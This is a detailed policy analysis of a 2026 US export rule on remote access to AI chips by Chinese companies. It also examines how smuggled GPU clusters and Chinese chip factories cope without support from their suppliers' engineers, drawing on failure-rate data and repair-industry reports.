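Such checks depend on accurate ownership records. A Chinese firm could rent through a Malaysian company with local directors and an owner in a secretive tax haven. BIS asks about indirect control because it anticipated such arrangements. But a data centre's compliance officer has only a questionnaire and a company register to work with, and the sales team may prefer not to know who controls the customer. Chinese buyers of H200s have a similar task, because BIS's licence conditions in the Federal Register require them to keep out unauthorised remote users.

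The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS thinks the risk of diversion there is high. Recipients are exempt if they have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier reports each month which chips it shipped, how many and to whom. These reports should give BIS a much better idea of where the chips are, at least on delivery. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or Entity List designations. It also reports that Malaysia's trade minister had promised that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

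Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or face "future export restrictions". The old rules still apply to shipments that were on their way when the rule took effect, if they arrive by December 21.

American-owned data centres abroad are still subject to the remote-access threshold. A Seattle company that runs a site in Singapore can receive chips there without a licence under the reporting exemption, but it needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. For remote access, then, the rule does not treat a trusted operator as sufficient protection.

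Two other kinds of use are exempt from the rule. One is the "commercial recommender system", software that only ranks, filters or suggests products and content, as online shops and social media companies do. Chinese companies can rent unlimited capacity for this if someone reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption is generous to firms such as ByteDance, whose recommendation systems are very large, and an operator may find it hard to confirm that a customer is not also training a language model on the same chips.

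The rule also does not apply to renting chips inside the United States, because it covers only exports and foreign transfers. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review conclude that the rule still lets a Chinese company rent there, though the ban on American support for military intelligence remains. A Chinese company may therefore rent 10,000 GPUs in Virginia but not in Malaysia. That difference is easier to justify for someone who trusts operators under American law, since American officials can search a building in Virginia.

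### What 12 million TPP buys

The National Law Review's lawyers converted the threshold into equipment.

| Hardware | Number needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 758 chips, or 95 eight-GPU servers |
| AMD MI325X | 574 chips |
| NVIDIA B200 | 334 chips |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | 5 racks |
| NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 | 4 racks |

A cluster at the new threshold is small by industry standards. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold. A cluster of 16,384 H100s, the size Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, is about 22 times the threshold.

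To see what a renter could train below the threshold, take 750 H100s running for a year. A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100's TPP of 15,832 therefore means about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If 40% of that speed goes into useful training, close to what ByteDance got from NVIDIA's free software, the sum is:

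750 chips × 990 trillion operations per second × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ operations

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take almost 11 years on 750 H100s and about six months on the cluster of 16,384.

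But Kaplan gave a ceiling, and some of those models may have used much less. A model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations would keep the 750 chips busy for a little over two years, which is still too slow to be useful. DeepSeek's V3 took much less computation. It used 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which at six operations per parameter per token comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A renter below the threshold could do that in roughly four months. So the rule allows a renter to train a model as large as one of the best Chinese models of late 2024, but probably not a leading model of 2026.

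The gap may shrink even if the rule doesn't change. An H100 does twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones but has the same TPP for both, so a team with DeepSeek's skill in 8-bit training gets more out of the same allowance. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. If that continues, the best model anyone can train on 750 H100s will improve each year, and BIS will have to lower the threshold to keep the same effect.

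A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, or 7,000 in all, without any operator crossing the threshold, provided none had many other Chinese customers. The company could hardly train one large model this way, because connections between distant sites are far slower than the network inside a cluster, and connecting the sites closely enough to work as one might make them "linked". But it could run ten separate experiments, or use the rented chips to answer customers' questions and reserve its own chips in China for training, and the rule seems to allow both.

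### Whether BIS had the power to do this

The rule departs from BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing capacity is not an export. WilmerHale adds that BIS had campaigned for a new law on remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one.

That law was to be the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet or through cloud services (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). The House of Representatives passed it on January 12, 2026. The Senate had its own version, S. 3519 (Wise, *House passes Remote Access Security Act to limit adversaries remote access*, 2026). The bill had not become law when BIS published its own rule in November, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027.

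Congress may address remote access without passing the Remote Access Security Act. At the start of December its leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill, and Eastland does not list the Act among them. One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress more say over chip exports. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House had added provisions to it on Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres. If those provisions survive, they may well strengthen BIS's position in court, depending on their wording.

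Some parts of the November rule are more open to legal challenge than others. BIS has long restricted exports according to what the buyer will do with them, as the supercomputer rule does, so refusing a licence for new chips because a Chinese company will rent them looks fairly safe. The demand that existing data centres get a licence to continue is more doubtful, since those chips stay in the same place and do the same work. WilmerHale observes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. But an operator that won in court might still regret it, because BIS can refuse its next shipment of chips, and few data centres can withstand that.

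The most contested part is BIS's new claim that its 2023 rule always covered chips bought on behalf of a Chinese company, including cases where the company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS invites firms that broke the rule on this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the claim contestable as it applies to past projects, and The National Law Review's lawyers openly scorn a ban that nobody had noticed for three years. They have a point, because BIS had let the trade grow openly.

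If this reading makes a 2024 sale illegal because a Chinese company rented most of the chips, then General Prohibition Ten also forbids anyone who knows this from servicing the machines. BIS gave its assurance to "bona fide" operators in May 2026, before the new reading, so it may not settle whether servicing is allowed.

### What Chinese companies stand to lose

The rule is too new to have a track record, and most of the evidence about its effects is forecasts. The most specific comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), whose unnamed sources say the Chinese company Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to NVIDIA chips abroad. That is a serious delay in a field where leading companies release several models a year, but Moonshot would still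 be releasing models. The forecast also assumes a complete cut-off, whereas BIS can grant licences and does not restrict smaller rentals. A company in Moonshot's position might also exaggerate the damage when asking its government for help, or play it down to investors.

According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. Some of this may return if BIS approves licences. SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese companies may move training to China and use foreign data centres mainly to run finished models.

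Such a move would weaken the case for controlling operators. A Chinese company that rents in Malaysia uses machines that somebody else can switch off, and leaves records with an operator that American officials can pressure. If it trains on Huawei chips or smuggled NVIDIA ones in Inner Mongolia instead, it probably gets less done, but nobody outside China can check its work or stop it. Supporters can answer that case-by-case licensing was designed for this choice. BIS could approve rentals for ordinary business on condition that the operator keeps detailed records, and refuse those that look like frontier training. As of early December 2026, though, BIS had not shown how it would decide.

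### Support from a distance

A supplier's engineer can look after machines on another continent over the same kind of connection that a customer uses to rent chips abroad. An engineer in Taipei can use the management network of a cluster in Jakarta to read error logs and temperatures, update firmware, reinstall an operating system or change network settings. Fixing even the eight-hour start-up fault in Lablup's cluster required only changes of this kind.

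The engineer in Taipei cannot replace a dead GPU, clean a dusty optical connector or stop a coolant leak, but she can tell a local technician which connector to clean and watch the error count fall as he does it. Together, a remote expert and an ordinary technician can do much of what a visiting engineer would do. A ban on visits that still allowed remote support would therefore do little except make difficult repairs slower.

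Remote support is also easier to misuse than an on-site visit. Someone running a smuggled cluster in Shenzhen could send its error logs to a friend at a legitimate company in Singapore, who could ask NVIDIA about them as if they came from his own machines. NVIDIA can check serial numbers and ask for diagnostic files, which should expose a careless customer. It is less likely to catch one who asks only general questions, and it has no control over a retired engineer who answers them for a fee.

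American law covers only some remote support. The bans on knowingly servicing smuggled machines and on American support for Chinese military intelligence apply wherever the engineer is. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule also covers the software and technology associated with AI chips, not only the chips. A supplier apparently needs a licence to send controlled software to a Malaysian data centre if it knows the centre rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company.

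Most support does not involve sending controlled software or teaching anyone. An engineer may log in and correct a wrong setting. If the machines are legal and the user is a civilian, no part of the rule seems to stop her, even when the cluster serves Chinese companies far above the threshold. The cluster's operator may be breaking the law by renting out the chips, while the engineer who keeps them running is not, unless she knows about the violation.

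The rule also does not appear to restrict who runs a foreign data centre. BIS counts the computing power that Chinese companies receive, and a Chinese contractor that administers a cluster for someone else receives none. A Malaysian operator with 20,000 GPUs and only Japanese customers could hire such a contractor to manage the machines from Beijing. The contractor's engineers would see every fault on a cluster that their employer could not legally buy. They would also have the administrators' passwords, which would make it easier to use idle chips without permission.

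## How well clusters run without the manufacturer's support

Supporters and opponents of withholding suppliers' engineers disagree about how badly a training cluster runs once its supplier stops helping. NVIDIA's statements favour the supporters, who expect it to run badly. In July 2025, after the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of its chips had entered China illegally, the company called data centres built from smuggled products a "losing proposition". It said that data centres need service and support, which it does not give to unauthorised products, according to Newsio's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a ‘losing proposition’* (2025). A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* added that diverted products get no updates either. In June 2026 the chief executive, Jensen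 Huang, told shareholders that building data centres from smuggled hardware was a dead end, according to The Next Web (2026).

NVIDIA does refuse support, but it is not a neutral judge of how much that matters. Some members of Congress want to track its chips, and their case is weaker if smuggled chips soon stop working. NVIDIA also insisted for years that its products had no black market, according to *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, NVIDIA's CEO, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026, that he did believe people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips. Failure records from large clusters, and what Chinese owners do when a chip breaks, are better evidence than the company's statements.

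### How often chips fail

The best-known failure record comes from Meta, which trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and described the run in 2024. In 54 days the run had 419 unexpected interruptions. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faults in the GPUs' memory caused 72. Software bugs, network faults and various other problems caused the rest. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a paper on chips that make arithmetic errors without reporting them, notes that Meta blamed such errors for six interruptions.

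The 148 chip faults and 72 memory faults give a rough annual failure rate:

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 chips × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9% a year

At that rate, about 75% of the chips would still work after three years if nobody repaired or replaced any. If the owner got four out of five failures repaired, the net loss would fall to 1.8% a year and about 95% would still work.

Without repairs, the share of fully working servers would fall much faster than the share of working GPUs, because one bad GPU can put all eight in a server out of use for a large training job. If 9% of GPUs failed each year, just over half of all servers would have a GPU fault within a year, and only about one in ten would still have eight working GPUs after three years. The owner can recover most of the loss by combining good GPUs from several broken servers, but that takes someone with the right skills.

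Meta's clusters have since become more reliable. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 GPUs, compared with about 3.8 in the Llama 3 run. Memory faults caused 155 of the newer job's 678 interruptions, and faults in the GPUs' computing circuits caused another 50. If each server held eight GPUs, these faults amount to a chip failure rate of roughly 3% a year, which would leave 91% of the chips working after three years without repairs.

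This lower rate may make the hardware look more reliable than it is. Salpekar and colleagues credit part of the improvement to removing misbehaving GPUs quickly, which prevents interruptions but takes those GPUs out of service. An owner who cannot get replacements has fewer GPUs to spare for removal.

However, a fault does not always mean a dead chip. In the same job, seven servers caused all 37 of the interruptions from numerical errors, so a count of interruptions exaggerates the number of broken machines. Other faults disappear when the program is restarted. This solved 23% of the failures in ByteDance's 19 large jobs and 73% in a study of a 256-GPU cluster cited by *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting training on the same hardware after a fault. The 9% estimate therefore probably overstates how many new, well-kept chips need repair.

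IBM's experience is better evidence for NVIDIA's position. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, reports that IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If IBM was counting servers, this agrees fairly well with Meta's figures, since chip failure rates of 3% and 9% a year would affect about 2% and 6% of eight-GPU servers a month. The 2% a month in the earlier illustration of a cluster without support is therefore a realistic rate of failure, but it is too pessimistic as a rate of permanent loss unless only the vendor can do the repairs.

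Operators can also prevent some failures themselves. The team behind BlueLM, a language model from the Chinese phone maker vivo, built its own cluster of thousands of GPUs. It cut the cluster's daily failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by working on recurring faults, such as memory errors, according to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025). The team may have had some help from its suppliers, but a twentyfold improvement is far more than most owners could get from a faster repair service.

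In very large clusters, the time lost to interruptions becomes a bigger problem than the broken parts. Salpekar and colleagues found that a job on about 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes and takes up to 10 minutes to restart, so the chips do useful work only 44% of the time. Meta's engineers then changed the software so that a failure stops only one group of machines while the others keep running. This raised the figure to 80% without making any part more reliable. At this scale, an operator without such software would lose more computing time to restarts than to several years of chip failures left unrepaired.

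A smaller cluster can run for months on spares alone. At a failure rate of 9% a year, a cluster of 2,000 H100s loses about 15 chips a month, so an owner with 100 spares could run it for more than six months without repairing anything. That is long enough for most training runs. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of about this size, and 2,000 H100s could do the same computation in about seven weeks at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier for rented H100s.

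### The repair trade in Shenzhen

Owners in China do not have to rely on spares, because a repair industry for these chips has developed there. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a July 2025 Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, describes about a dozen small companies that repair NVIDIA's AI chips, mostly H100s and A100s. Reuters spoke to two of them in Shenzhen.

The larger of the two repair firms had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. By July 2025 its owners had set up a separate company for this work, which repaired up to 500 AI chips a month. Its premises include a room for 256 servers, where staff recreate a customer's data centre to test repairs. With eight GPUs in each server, the room would hold 2,048, the same number DeepSeek used to train V3. The second firm had switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them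 earlier in 2025 and could repair up to 200 a month.

These firms test software, repair fans, find faults in circuit boards and GPU memory, and replace broken parts. The larger firm charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU, and the smaller one charges about a tenth of the chip's original price. At the larger firm's prices, repairs for a cluster of 10,000 H100s with a 9% annual failure rate would cost $1.3 million to $2.5 million a year. That is less than 1% of the servers' cost, at the $300,000 each assumed earlier.

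Official support is still better. In other countries, NVIDIA usually replaces a defective GPU under warranty, which normally lasts three years, whereas a Chinese owner gets the old chip back, repaired. The BlueLM team found that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair, and excluded them from large training runs. An owner with many repaired chips might also reserve them for smaller jobs, leaving fewer for training a large model.

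The repair trade grew quickly. In less than a year, the larger firm went from repairing its first AI chips to repairing 500 a month, apparently without any help from NVIDIA. Its staff had learned to repair circuit boards on gaming GPUs, which are legal consumer goods that break in large numbers. This gives opponents of servicing controls a strong example of skill spreading by a route that export law does not cover.

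### Can the repair firms keep up?

The number of repairs China needs depends on how many chips smugglers have brought in. The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that used data on both supply and sales. For supply, it added up the chips that smugglers allegedly diverted from legal supply chains, based on indictments and news reports, then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases. It assumed that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. For sales, it multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells.

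The two methods gave roughly similar central estimates, equivalent to 530,000 and 700,000 H100s. The combined estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Since newer chips count as more than one H100, the central estimate corresponds to about 466,000 chips.

Trade records give the estimate some support. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Sloppy record-keeping could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

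Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes NVIDIA calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket". That is defensible from the seller's side, because Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled compute makes up only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but this is still a large amount for China.

The failure rate is less certain. Industry sources told Reuters that an NVIDIA GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. That implies 20% to 50% of chips need repair each year, several times the rate estimated from Meta's records.

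| Source of the failure rate | Chips failing each year | Working after three years, no repairs | Working after three years, four in five repaired | Failures a month among 466,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 3% | 91% | 98% | 1,200 |
| Meta's Llama 3 run | 9% | 75% | 95% | 3,500 |
| Chinese industry sources, five years between repairs | 20% | 51% | 88% | 7,800 |
| Chinese industry sources, two years between repairs | 50% | 13% | 73% | 19,400 |

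The two firms that Reuters interviewed could repair 700 chips a month between them. If the other ten or so were similar on average, the whole trade could handle about 4,200. That would be enough at either of Meta's rates, but only about half of what China would need at 20% a year and less than a quarter at 50%.

Smuggled chips probably fail more often than Meta's did. Meta's runs used fairly new GPUs in well-kept buildings, while some of the chips in China had been running around the clock for years. But people in the repair business may overstate the failure rate, because they mainly see chips that break and they gain if customers expect frequent repairs. A rate between 9% and 20% seems plausible for hard-worked H100s, though this is a guess. If the rate were 20% and the shops could repair 4,200 chips a month, about three-quarters of the smuggled chips would still work after three years.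 NVIDIA would have released several newer generations by then.

This comparison could be wrong in either direction. The repair firms also work on chips that entered China legally, so only part of their capacity goes to smuggled chips. "Up to 500" describes a good month, and some repairs must fail. On the other hand, Reuters counted the firms in July 2025 and Epoch AI counted the chips five months later, when most chips that had arrived that year were still too new to need much repair. The trade has had time to grow since then, and the work pays well enough to attract new firms. Large owners may also employ their own repair staff, who would not be in Reuters' count.

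Buyers' behaviour is further evidence against NVIDIA's "losing proposition" claim. Epoch AI thinks smuggled hardware can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose from about 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. Chinese companies are unlikely to have bought more chips at these prices in 2025 if those from 2024 had stopped working, though they had few good alternatives and may have been willing to accept poor reliability.

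### Liquid-cooled racks and firmware

Huang argued to shareholders that an advanced AI data centre is one large system of hardware, software and networking that needs continuing support. This describes a GB300 rack better than an H100 server. A shop that learned by repairing gaming GPUs can repair an H100 with much the same skills, but a GB300 rack also has coolant connections, nine switch trays and firmware that has to work together across all its parts.

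A fault in a rack also affects more chips. If GPUs failed at the Llama 3 rate, a rack of 72 would have a chip fault about every eight weeks, and a server with eight about every 17 months. The operator may be able to shut down the faulty tray and keep using the other 17, so the immediate loss would be four GPUs, but a leak or a failed pump could stop the whole rack.

Good public figures on how often liquid-cooled racks fail are hard to find. Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, but that job probably used air-cooled servers. Supercomputer centres have staff who know liquid cooling, so it should be easier to find someone in China to repair a pump than to repair a switch tray. A replacement tray has to come from NVIDIA or another rack.

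Losing firmware updates probably does less harm than it seems, because firmware does not expire when support ends and a stable rack can keep running the versions it arrived with. The loss matters more if those versions contain a serious bug. Salpekar and colleagues describe one in the firmware of Meta's solid-state drives that left a growing number of drives unable to save more data. An owner without access to a corrected version would have to replace such drives or tolerate the failures. New designs tend to have more such bugs, so a smuggler's customer takes a bigger risk with a rack from the first months of production than with one built two years later. Newer training software may also eventually require newer firmware.

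At least a few of these racks have reached China. Bloomberg's article in The Straits Times describes loan documents from November 2026 that list a GB300 NVL72 rack at a data centre in Shanghai. A Chinese company had offered it as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). Bloomberg matched the serial number to a rack built by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. Huang once said that such systems, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle.

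The documents show that the rack was installed but not whether it works. The bank evidently expected it to keep some value, but it may have been counting on reselling the parts, which would not require the rack to run. The company behind the loan had advertised for engineers to work on H100s and H200s, so it seems to have planned to run its machines with its own staff.

Most of the other hardware that journalists have traced is easier to maintain. *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that The New York Times traced nearly 400 restricted servers to companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui. The servers held H100s, H200s and only 28 chips from the Blackwell generation, which also includes the GB200 and GB300 racks.

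Buyers can get Blackwell chips without a liquid-cooled rack. NVIDIA's B200 and B300 also come in eight-GPU servers, some of them air-cooled, and in mid-2025 dealers in China asked more than 3 million yuan (about $420,000) for a server with B200s. Epoch AI thinks B200s and B300s made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025. Racks may well be harder to run without NVIDIA's help, but this will matter more if NVIDIA starts selling its best chips only in racks.

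### Huawei's engineers at DeepSeek

Smuggled NVIDIA chips are a mature product, but buyers run them without NVIDIA's help. DeepSeek was in the opposite position with Huawei, which gave it a lot of help with a product that was not ready.

After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese officials encouraged it to train the next one, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of NVIDIA's. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* reports that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on the Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) reports that the company went back to NVIDIA chips for training, kept Huawei's for running finished models, and missed its planned release date. These accounts derive from one Financial Times report in August 2025, which relied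 on three unnamed sources.

Critics of the Ascend chips blamed unstable operation, slower connections between chips than NVIDIA's, and inferior software (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Huawei's newest server at the time linked 384 Ascend chips and had more raw computing power than NVIDIA's GB200 rack, so a shortage of computing power was probably not the problem.

Huawei's engineers were probably the best people in the world to help, because they knew the chips, could call the designers, and had strong commercial and political reasons to succeed. If they could not get a run to finish, a supplier's expert help is not enough to make an immature system work. The help may still have been useful, since DeepSeek might have got even less far without it. But DeepSeek then chose to train on chips whose maker cannot legally supply repairs or replacements for restricted products in China. For DeepSeek, at least,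 mature hardware and software that its staff already knew mattered more than access to the supplier's engineers.

Ascend chips have done better since then, at first with easier work. In June 2026 a team led by Huawei post-trained DeepSeek's largest V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training refines a model after pre-training, the stage in which it learns from trillions of words. Pre-training usually takes most of the computation and puts more strain on the cluster. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported the same result but noted that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in general.

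The strongest result came from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that pre-trained its LongCat 2.0 model, also with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that this took about 33 days and about 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as DeepSeek's V3. Meituan says that it never had to return to an earlier version of the model because of an error. It did not name the chips but said that they had less memory than an NVIDIA H800. Cunningham infers that they were probably Huawei's Ascend 910B or something similar, which would make them older than the 910C. If so, the largest known training run on Chinese chips relied on hardware that engineers had had years to get used to.

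Meituan's engineers also adapted LongCat to the hardware. Among other things, they moved part of the work from calculation to memory and arranged the machines in groups of up to 48 with fast connections inside each group, which the company says made pre-training about 30% faster. Huawei or another supplier may have helped with some of this. The cluster was probably still inefficient. Cunningham assumes that it made progress only 40% to 75% of the time, compared with 95% to 97% for Meta's 32,000-GPU job. Cunningham also estimates that, for training, one GPU in a GB300 rack does the work of eight to ten Ascend chips.

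DeepSeek has also become a source of expertise for Huawei's customers. On September 30, 2026, it published Ascend versions of six of its software tools. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, argue that neither company could have done this alone. Huawei supplied the chips and their basic software, while DeepSeek supplied demanding models and the engineers to make the chips run them well. Shan and Patel call the Ascend software "already mature and well developed". That may be too generous for pre-training, but the description would have been hard to justify a year earlier. Huawei's engineers were useful over those months because they could change the product in response to what DeepSeek found. A field engineer who repairs finished NVIDIA servers has a much narrower job that someone else can learn.

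DeepSeek now routinely runs finished models on Huawei's Ascend chips. On December 1, 2026, it published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model to customers on these chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). A Chinese analyst told the state-run Global Times that small teams would no longer have to start from scratch (*Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). A team that can download this code needs less help from Huawei or DeepSeek. DeepSeek's figures put the speed at which each Ascend 950DT chip produces text at about 42% of an NVIDIA Blackwell chip's, according to the Taiwanese news outlet UDN's *陸國產算力帶動 德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%*.

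UDN also quotes a Deutsche Bank analyst who thinks that large-scale pre-training in China still depends on foreign computing power. DeepSeek may soon test this. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites industry sources who say the company will train its next major model on Ascend chips, which would be its second attempt after failing in 2025.

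## What happened when engineers left Chinese chip factories

SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, relies on Dutch, Japanese and American equipment to make the Ascend chips on which DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model. Since October 2022, US law has barred the American toolmakers from servicing SMIC's advanced production lines. Chip factories are a better test than AI clusters of how quickly a customer can replace a supplier's engineers, because in several cases suppliers withdrew their engineers from a working plant.

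### What toolmakers' staff do in a factory

A factory builds a chip in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film, a lithography scanner prints a pattern on it with light, and an etching machine removes the material the pattern leaves exposed. Other machines measure the result. A wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times, and a bad layer near the end can ruin weeks of work.

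Chipmaking machines lose accuracy as parts wear, residue builds up inside chambers, and the scanner's laser weakens. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes how ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of etching and deposition tools, station full-time staff in customers' factories to recalibrate machines, swap parts and do preventive maintenance. One such job is replacing the excimer laser that produces a scanner's deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The laser comes from a specialist supplier, such as ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. A factory that loses ASML's support therefore needs both a technician who can install the laser and a supplier willing to sell it.

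Engineers also work on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that are usable. Small errors compound across layers. Suppose a chip has 20 critical layers and each one spoils 1% of the chips. The yield is then 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If the machines drift and each layer spoils 3%, the yield drops to about 54%, although every machine is still running.

SMIC has less room for error than most chipmakers. It cannot buy ASML's best scanners, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so it prints its finest patterns by exposing the same layer several times with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Each exposure must align with the previous one to within a few nanometres. A slightly misadjusted scanner might still make usable car chips but ruin AI processors.

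### Fujian Jinhua, 2018

Fujian Jinhua was a state-backed start-up that wanted to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. According to the South China Morning Post, it had begun trial production in 2018 and its $5.65 billion factory was nearly finished. Caixin Global's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018) puts its staff at about 1,000 and its pilot line at 5,000 usable wafers a month. Engineers from ASML and the American company KLA were on the factory floor, teaching staff to use the two companies' machines.

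The United States added Fujian Jinhua to the Entity List effective October 30, 2018. The U.S. Department of Commerce said in *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) that Jinhua's new capacity probably relied on American technology and threatened American suppliers. Staff from Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, left the day the ban was announced, and KLA and Lam Research also recalled their engineers.

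The departure of engineers from United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese chipmaker, mattered at least as much. Jinhua had licensed its manufacturing process from UMC, which had sent about 300 engineers to get the factory working. In early November, US prosecutors charged both companies with stealing secrets from the American memory maker Micron (a judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024). By early 2019, more than 200 of the engineers had gone home, according to BusinessDay, leaving Jinhua without people who knew how to increase DRAM production. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* cites a Financial Times report that production would halt by March because Jinhua was running out of imported materials.

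Roughly five months after the ban, Jinhua's factory was about to go from making 5,000 wafers a month to making none. This is the clearest success for controls of this kind, but it is hard to say how much of it was due to the engineers leaving. Jinhua lost American machines, parts, materials, the toolmakers' staff and most of its UMC team at almost the same time. Even if the toolmakers had left their people in place, the factory would have run out of materials.

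Jinhua eventually found new engineers. In *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*, Lu cites a 2022 Nikkei Asia report that Huawei staff had arrived to help restart the factory and convert it to logic chips. In *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, on a defence forum, PopularScience and sunnymaxi passed on a claim that Jinhua now mass-produces DRAM of its own design and planned to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Anonymous posts are poor evidence, and this claim may well be wrong. Even if it is true, the ban set Jinhua back several years in a business where a new generation of memory appears every two or three years.

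### Yangtze Memory, 2022

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) makes NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones and solid-state drives. Unlike Jinhua, it was already selling chips in volume when American toolmakers began withdrawing their engineers in October 2022, within days of the new US-person rule. BIS added YMTC to the Entity List that December, which made American parts and machines harder to get as well.

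YMTC is now much bigger. Its revenue exceeded 20 billion yuan (about $2.9 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, and it produced over 10% of the world's NAND, according to Global Times' *Two memory chipmakers push ahead with IPOs* (2026). Revenue overstates the company's growth, because memory prices rose steeply over that year. The market share is better evidence, though it comes from Chinese media, which have a patriotic motive to report success. Jiemian News' *China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens* cites a source who expects YMTC's total capacity to more than double once its new production lines are fully running.

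Good public figures for YMTC's monthly output just before and after the engineers left are hard to find, so it is unclear how much production fell in late 2022 and 2023, or what the company would be making today if the engineers had stayed. But the factory was running and expanding three and a half years later, so losing American service engineers did not cripple it for long.

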